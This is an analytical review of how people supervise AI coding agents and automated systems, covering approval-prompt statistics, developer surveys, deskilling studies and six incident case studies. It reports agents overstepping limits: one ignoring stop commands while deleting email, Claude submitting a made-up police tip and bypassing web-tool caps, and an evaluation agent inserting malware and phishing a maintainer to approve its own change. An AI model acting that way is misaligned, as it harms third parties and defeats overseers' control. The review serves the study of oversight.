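Experiments on supervision last minutes or hours, and participants rarely have anything of their own at stake. Records of everyday use cover months of work on people's own files, so they can reveal habits that take longer to form, such as turning off approval prompts. But usually nobody knows which recorded requests were dangerous. People also choose their own tasks and settings, so two groups of users may differ for reasons unrelated to how they supervise.

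### What an approval rate can mean

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Very different reviewers could also arrive at 97%, as these examples with 10,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, illustrate:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
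|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.9% | 10 | 0 |
| Careful but imperfect | 97% | 9 | 291 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97% | 0.3 on average | about 300 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic. Refusals may have fallen from 7% to 3% because users grew tired of prompts, or because the agent made fewer requests that users would object to.

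Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, but refuse 3% of prompts. Anthropic concludes from this that people examine plans more critically. That is plausible, since a plan arrives at a natural pause and describes the whole task. But a plan also contains many choices to disagree with, and a user may send it back just to refine it, so the gap partly reflects differences between plans and prompts themselves.

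The figures on skipped prompts are more informative, because users cannot refuse a request they are never shown. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that turns permission prompts off. 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about a shell command. Some of them may have been working in an isolated environment, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but the published figures do not count those sessions separately.

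### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users skip manual approval more often but also interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

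Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported instead that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns were still uninterrupted.

Interruptions do not directly replace approval, because people mostly interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the five most common categories was specifically about preventing a dangerous action.

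Experience may not cause the change. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing the settings to what they already preferred. And if automatic approval leads to longer turns, users have more chances to interrupt each one.

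Fewer interventions can also be a sign that an agent has improved. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Claude Code is only one product, so Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

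Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible. An operator who had to approve only those would see one request for every 125 actions, and might have time to read each one. This assumes that software can reliably identify irreversible actions in advance. Claude may not have identified them reliably, because it could not see the wider systems in which the actions took place.

### Harm with and without prompts

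Some records include the outcome of an action as well as the user's response to it. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% for flagged sessions with the automated reviewer.

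This agrees with Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 testers, and these users were doing real work. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with the automated reviewer. The published percentages would then give 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the reviewer. Without the number of flagged sessions in each mode, we cannot tell which mode had more harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

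Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public complaints about coding agents misusing files, made between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them (36%). In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompts were uninformative; some complaints involved both problems. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 complaints and failures of the surrounding software to 218, so user review was seldom the only problem.

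One user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start without prompts. These figures are not comparable, so their closeness is not evidence that turning prompts off adds almost no risk. The reports cover 13 products over two years, many people who lose files never complain publicly, and a report may leave out whether prompts were on.

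Among the reports that made clear when the user noticed the harm, 83% said the user noticed immediately. Among those that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it. Noticing immediately often didn't help because the deletion had already finished. The 83% figure is probably higher than the rate for agent use in general, because people who never discover a problem cannot report it. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user remained unaware, which typically involved stolen passwords or keys.

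### How developers describe their own supervision

Interviews can explain habits that usage records show only as clicks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), the first author interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the authors did.

These developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain commands, divided large tasks into small ones and worked through plans with the agent. One described questioning a plan by asking, "why do you think we need two classes?" Such exchanges would help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans.

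The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Small tasks finished quickly, and correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one participant preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. They checked the result afterwards, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used:

- They judged the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming that the agent had followed the plan.
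- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an unmanageable amount of material, not as laziness. That is fair, and some developers still read every line when the code was part of a larger system. But the shortcuts are least reliable when developers most need them. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the defects that the supplied tests did not detect. One interviewee shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line but had little basis for recognising a subtle mistake.

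Another interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. That is a better check than asking one agent twice, but it works only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

Live monitoring may have become more common since those interviews. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns from the interviews. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a task. The difference may also reflect the earlier study's small, mostly Microsoft sample and the short tasks its participants gave their agents.

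Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, who had three hours to deliver some code, planned to ship it without reading it if it worked.

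People also check some requests more carefully than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so with unexpected requests. An overall approval rate does not show these differences. Someone who approves every file read without looking but carefully checks every deletion may be using limited attention well, provided that the files contain no secrets.

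One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. A permission prompt normally lets the user refuse one action, but the user may want to rule out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users do either.

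### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A programmer can review an agent's code thoroughly and still miss what the agent did while writing it. For example, the agent may run a command that sends a password to an outsider and leaves no trace in the finished code.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how closely they check an agent's code and the actions it asks to take. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% said so, a difference that could be due to chance. Of everyone who answered, 21% said they often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% said the same of requests to use the internet or connected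 tools.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents heavily may hear about more problems and also approve more requests. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving more actions without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

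Developers in the survey who gave their agents more autonomy approved more actions without close review, but they were no more likely to use safeguards. The survey therefore offers little evidence that developers who approved actions quickly were relying on sandboxes or other limits instead of prompts, which would have made quick approval reasonable. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents had done, so most would have had trouble finding a harmful action later.

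Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly which lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Inspecting diffs may encourage care in general, or careful people may be more likely to inspect them.

All these answers are self-reports, and people may overestimate their own care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The groups were different, but the contrast is a reason to treat such claims cautiously. Response quality is also a problem, as Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, most of them because respondents finished too quickly.

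### Overrides in hospitals and courts

In some workplaces, people override a system routinely. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsafe doses and drugs that interact badly. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these warnings in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings.

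Nanji, Slight and colleagues analysed 157,483 medication alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and the researchers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for advice about patients' kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would therefore discourage many appropriate overrides of allergy warnings along with the inappropriate overrides of kidney advice.

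A high override rate does not prove that operators are exercising independent judgment. A doctor who overrides most alerts from prescribing software and a programmer who approves 97% of a coding agent's prompts may be behaving in the same way, since both usually choose the response that interrupts work least. The software warns against an action the doctor has already chosen, so work continues when the doctor overrides the warning, while the coding agent proposes the action itself, so work continues when the programmer approves it.

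In many American courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have done either, which makes the override hard to evaluate.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges to compare the judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A court that removed the judges' power to override would improve the average decision but lose the contribution of the few who used it well. An institution with enough cases to measure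 individual performance could instead learn from those few, for example by finding out what information they use.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a good overseer may get worse if the system does most of the work. Automation takes over routine tasks and leaves the operator to monitor it and handle the exceptions, so the operator practises less and follows the process less closely. When something unusual happens, the operator has to take over in a situation that demands more skill than the routine work did.

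The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, counting only procedures done without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures beforehand and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

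The drop is larger than chance would normally produce, but the study compared two three-month periods and did not randomly assign anyone to use AI. The mix of patients having unassisted procedures may have changed, for instance if doctors began to use the AI on those most likely to have growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

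A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

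| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement. However, the three who had found polyps least often before the AI was introduced each performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure, the group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

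The trial is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. The Polish study's odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. That interval overlaps the Norwegian one for experienced doctors, so chance could explain the difference between the two results. The Norwegian ratios also do not adjust for differences between patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older and a smaller share had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences made polyps more likely and could hide a small loss. Any skill these doctors gained from ordinary practice could also hide one.

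The studies also measured somewhat different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while routinely using it on others, whereas doctors in the Norwegian trial lost access to it. Doctors who expect the AI to point out growths may search less carefully when it is off, even if their skill has not declined. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

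Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who delegate work have fewer chances to gather evidence, question assumptions and practise the task, so they become less able to judge the agent's work. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, developers use those approvals to train the next agent, and the training rewards more output of that kind.

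The paper contains no new measurements. It relies on research into other forms of automation and AI use, and on developers' accounts of losing touch with their code. None of this establishes how much worse people become at supervising agents, or how quickly. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent proposes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences are a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but they are not evidence that it will fail.

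The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that a better AI can make oversight weaker, because the human does less of the work. But weaker oversight doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose an agent makes 20 dangerous requests in 10,000 and its operator catches 60% of them, so 8 get through. If a better agent makes only 5 and the operator's catch rate falls to 20%, 4 get through. The number that get through rises only if the operator's skill declines faster than the agent improves, though the remaining errors may be more serious or harder to detect.

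Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. Planted errors would provide a known number of requests that the operator should refuse, which ordinary usage records lack, and could also give operators feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, since an employer could use the same results to evaluate staff.

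## Incident reports: what stopped the harm and what did not

Incident investigations start from an action that caused harm or nearly did, so unlike most usage records, they identify something that somebody should have stopped. They can show that a safeguard failed in a particular way, but not how often it does. Three of the six cases below involve older machines, and the other three involve AI agents. For each case, the questions are which limit applied, what the operator saw, how much time there was and what ended the event.

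### Therac-25: a machine that checked itself

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine relied largely on software for protection that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had provided in hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

The best-documented accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons, then corrected the mistake. The screen showed the settings as verified. But the correction came so fast that one part of the software used the new setting while another kept the old one, and the program apparently never compared the two. When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54".

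The operator had almost no way of knowing what had happened. The display indicated an underdose, with 6 of the 202 requested units of radiation delivered. A sheet on the machine explained the error code only as "dose input 2." The patient was in a shielded room, where the video link was unplugged and the audio link was broken. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up to find help. The patient, who died five months later, had been prescribed 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second.

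Nobody could have stopped the first dose once it began. The "P" key worked much like a permission prompt, so the operator could have refused to continue, but she had learned from experience to press it. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, malfunctions were common and most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible, so, like the Volvo drivers who hit the bag, she expected the machine to protect people by itself.

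The hospital could also override the machine by taking it out of use, and it did so the next day. But engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, withdrew the machine immediately. He and the operator worked out that the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly, as experienced staff did.

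AECL later added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, an inspection of the scanning and energy selection code had found no improper paths, but the code was too complex for the inspectors to be confident it was reliable. A reference monitor has to be small enough to verify for the same reason.

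Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, noticed that fuses on the centre's Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced the problem to the same software bug that killed people on the Therac-25. On the Therac-20, the bug was only a nuisance because independent hardware circuits kept the beam off. This is the strongest evidence for an architectural limit in any of the six cases, because the same error occurred with and without one. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that designers of safety-critical systems still often replace hardware backups with software.

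### Three Mile Island: an override based on the wrong reading

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the automatic safety systems responded correctly, but the operators overrode them. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of a presidential commission led by John Kemeny, describes the sequence of events. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

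A light on the control panel went out when the power that opened the valve shut off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. They had other evidence of a leak, such as a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve. But a valve there had been leaking before the accident, so they were used to high readings. More than 100 alarms also went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

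About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the tank that regulates the system's pressure and concluded that the system had too much water. Their training had stressed the danger of letting the system fill completely, so they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction. The commission judged that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the emergency cooling on. A backup valve stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m., but by then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

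These operators had the authority, working controls and more than two hours to intervene, but they had no reliable reading of the valve's position, and their other readings fitted a wrong explanation. The emergency pumps were a built-in safeguard that the operators could turn down, so the pumps protected the reactor only while the operators believed it needed water. Preventing operators from turning the pumps down would have saved this reactor, but it could have caused damage in an accident where the pumps started by mistake.

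### The Uber test drive: a warning at the last moment

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

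The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because they worried about false alarms. The operator therefore heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact. In the driving studies, drivers took more than two seconds on average to take over in urgent situations.

The operator could also see the road through the windscreen, but spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. For example, Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars a few months earlier.

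Volvo had built the car with an automatic braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and greatly reduced the impact speed in the other three. Disabling it removed a separate mechanism that could brake without the operator and left a rule that the operator must watch the road. Keeping the system on might not have made the test programme safer overall, because conflicting brake commands from the two systems could have caused other accidents.

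### An agent that did not stop when told to

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini and took messages from Yue's phone. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident. Yue asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the record of a long session. According to Yue, the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent began clearing out old email.

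Yue could see this on the phone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and by 6:03 had told it three times to stop. The agent carried on, and Yue ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which Yue told the agent it had stopped only when Yue "killed all the processes on the host". The incident entry from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. A note among the agent's commands referred to moving mail to the trash, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

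Yue noticed the problem, understood it and had the authority to stop the agent, but she had no way to do so from her phone. Her original instruction and her stop messages were both policy-based limits, which depended on the model following them. Ending the processes worked regardless of what the model would have done next. A button on the phone that ended those processes or withdrew the agent's access to the account would have saved her the run, and read-only access would have prevented the deletions.

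Afterwards the agent acknowledged breaking the rule and promised not to do it again. The promise offered no protection, because the next compaction could remove it too.

The evidence for this case is one user's posts and screenshots, and the explanation comes from Yue, not from an independent investigation. The explanation is still plausible, because Zhong and colleagues found other agents that had lost an instruction in the same way.

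### Actions that nobody was watching

In the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, no operator was watching closely enough to intervene. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: Anthropic's model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

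The most troubling form submission was a police tip. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached one about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that the model submitted a tip including the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as the model producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

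A better instruction might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before submitting a form. It submitted the form anyway, several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. A model can therefore break a rule by mistake if it misjudges what a button does. Technical limits also failed when they had gaps. Anthropic had capped the length of requests to some of its web tools, partly to block attacks, but several models got around the cap with shortened links.

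Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The tip had done no apparent harm, because the police had flagged it as spam and never forwarded it to the department's crime centre. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. If the tip had reached detectives, prompt detection would have let Anthropic withdraw it before they spent time on it.

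Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring and security measures reliably catch such behaviour. An earlier suspension had covered only cybersecurity evaluations and some other high-risk ones. The broader suspension is an architectural limit, and it forced Anthropic to drop some public evaluations and run others offline. Search Engine Journal notes that the report announced no change to web access in the products customers use.

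Anthropic also introduced measures that detect and block such actions during most evaluations and most internal use of its frontier models as agents. In tests, these measures blocked every case in the report, though Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related tool, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person, so stopping the action doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds.

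### Malicious code that people refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious behaviour in one of its own evaluations. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the worst sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

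AISI had isolated the agents from its other internal systems, and that limit held. But it had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. It also hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

AISI's staff learned of the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began checking within minutes, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

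The malicious code never got into the project. The agent could propose a change but needed the maintainer's approval to add it, so for this purpose it was a propose-only system. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on Reuters reporting, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the proposed change and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The maintainer confirmed this and closed the request.

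The people reviewing the code met all four conditions for a real override. They noticed the problem, could inspect the code itself as well as the agent's description of it, and had the authority to refuse. They also had as long as they needed, because the code could not affect the project until someone accepted it. The agent tried to get around the review by sending the maintainer messages designed to steal login details, which would have let it approve its own change. That attempt also failed, but it shows that an agent could bypass an approval step by taking over the approver's account.

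AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and warns against generalising from the case. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to complete within its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions. AISI could not establish whether, or when, the agent treated its targets in its reasoning as real people rather than as part of the exercise.

### The six cases compared

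| Case | Which limit applied | What the operator saw | Time available | What ended the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 in Tyler | Checks within the machine's own software; not architectural | An apparent underdose and an unexplained code | Less than a second per overdose; three weeks between patients | A physicist withdrew the machine after the second overdose |
| Three Mile Island | Automatic emergency cooling; architectural, but operators could turn it down | A light that showed the command, and over 100 alarms | More than two hours | Operators closed a backup valve, too late to save the core |
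| Uber | A rule to watch the road; policy-based | A phone, then an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds from first detection | The collision |
| Yue's email | An instruction to wait; policy-based | The agent's commands as they ran | A few minutes | Yue ended the agent's processes at the computer |
| Anthropic's police tip | Incomplete instructions; policy-based | Nothing at the time | None before submission; 72 days until discovery | The police treated the tip as spam |
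| AISI's evaluation | Isolation from internal systems and the project's approval step; both architectural | AISI: an alert after three days. Reviewers: the code itself | As long as the reviewers needed | Reviewers refused the code; AISI stopped the runs |

Only the reviewers of the malicious code prevented the main harm, and theirs was the only case in which the action needed a person's approval to take effect. In the other cases, people had to interrupt an action already under way or found out about it afterwards. The Uber operator had five seconds and Yue had a few minutes, which was too little time with the controls and warnings available to them.

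Extra time did not help people who misunderstood the situation. The operators at Three Mile Island had over two hours, but they turned down the cooling in the first few minutes. The hospital in Tyler had more than two weeks to investigate the first overdose before it put the machine back into use. Operators who see many harmless alarms learn to explain away real ones. At Three Mile Island the pipe was often hot, and in Tyler the machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so people in both places had a familiar explanation for a warning sign.

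Better information could have changed what happened at Tyler and Three Mile Island. It would have done little for Yue, who already knew what the agent was doing, but a remote stop control could have saved most of Yue's email. Such a control would not have helped at Tyler, where the radiation dose lasted less than a second. Organisations can use the four conditions to identify which repair a system needs, instead of adding another warning by default.

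### What investigations leave out

The five failures in these six cases don't establish how often human overrides fail in general, because investigators study accidents and near misses. When an operator refuses a bad request and work carries on, there is usually nothing to investigate. The recorded cases therefore differ systematically from the unrecorded ones, which is known as a *selection effect*.

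Published reports can greatly understate how often operators stop harm. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and operators stop 900. If half of the 100 failures lead to a published report, but only one in 100 of the successful overrides does, readers will see 50 failures and 9 successes. They would estimate a catch rate of about 15%, when the true rate is 90%. Correcting for this requires knowing how likely each kind of event is to be reported.

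In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. There was no serious damage because the plant was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The Kemeny commission found that the manufacturer and the regulator had both looked into the event, but that nobody told other plants what operators should do in the same situation. Borger's blown fuses are a similar example. The Therac-20's hardware had been blocking the dangerous state for as long as the Chicago centre had owned the machine, but nobody recognised that those shutdowns were a safeguard working until people had died elsewhere.

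Harm can go unrecorded too, so we can't assume that the missing cases are all successes. A patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a burn after treatment on a Therac-25 in December 1985. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused it, and the staff eventually put the injury down to "cause unknown". They identified it as an overdose only after a second patient was injured there about a year later.

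The same problem affects searches of AI transcripts, because a company that looks harder will report more incidents even if its models behave no worse. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor basis for comparing companies. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which the company discovered by reviewing old transcripts. That review missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

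Investigations also vary in depth. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, points out that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete. We know most about the Tyler accidents because Hager was so persistent. Hindsight also distorts reports, because an investigator knows which of 100 alarms mattered, while the operator did not know this at the time.

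AISI's report avoids part of the problem because AISI reviewed all 122 runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Its figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these rates are unreliable, because the runs were not independent (some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones) and the faulty prompts may have affected one model more than the other.

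This case is a useful counterweight to the other five because it records a refusal that worked. We know about it largely because AISI had a serious incident to explain. Maintainers of public software may regularly reject malicious code without anyone reporting it, so such successes could be far more common than the published record suggests.

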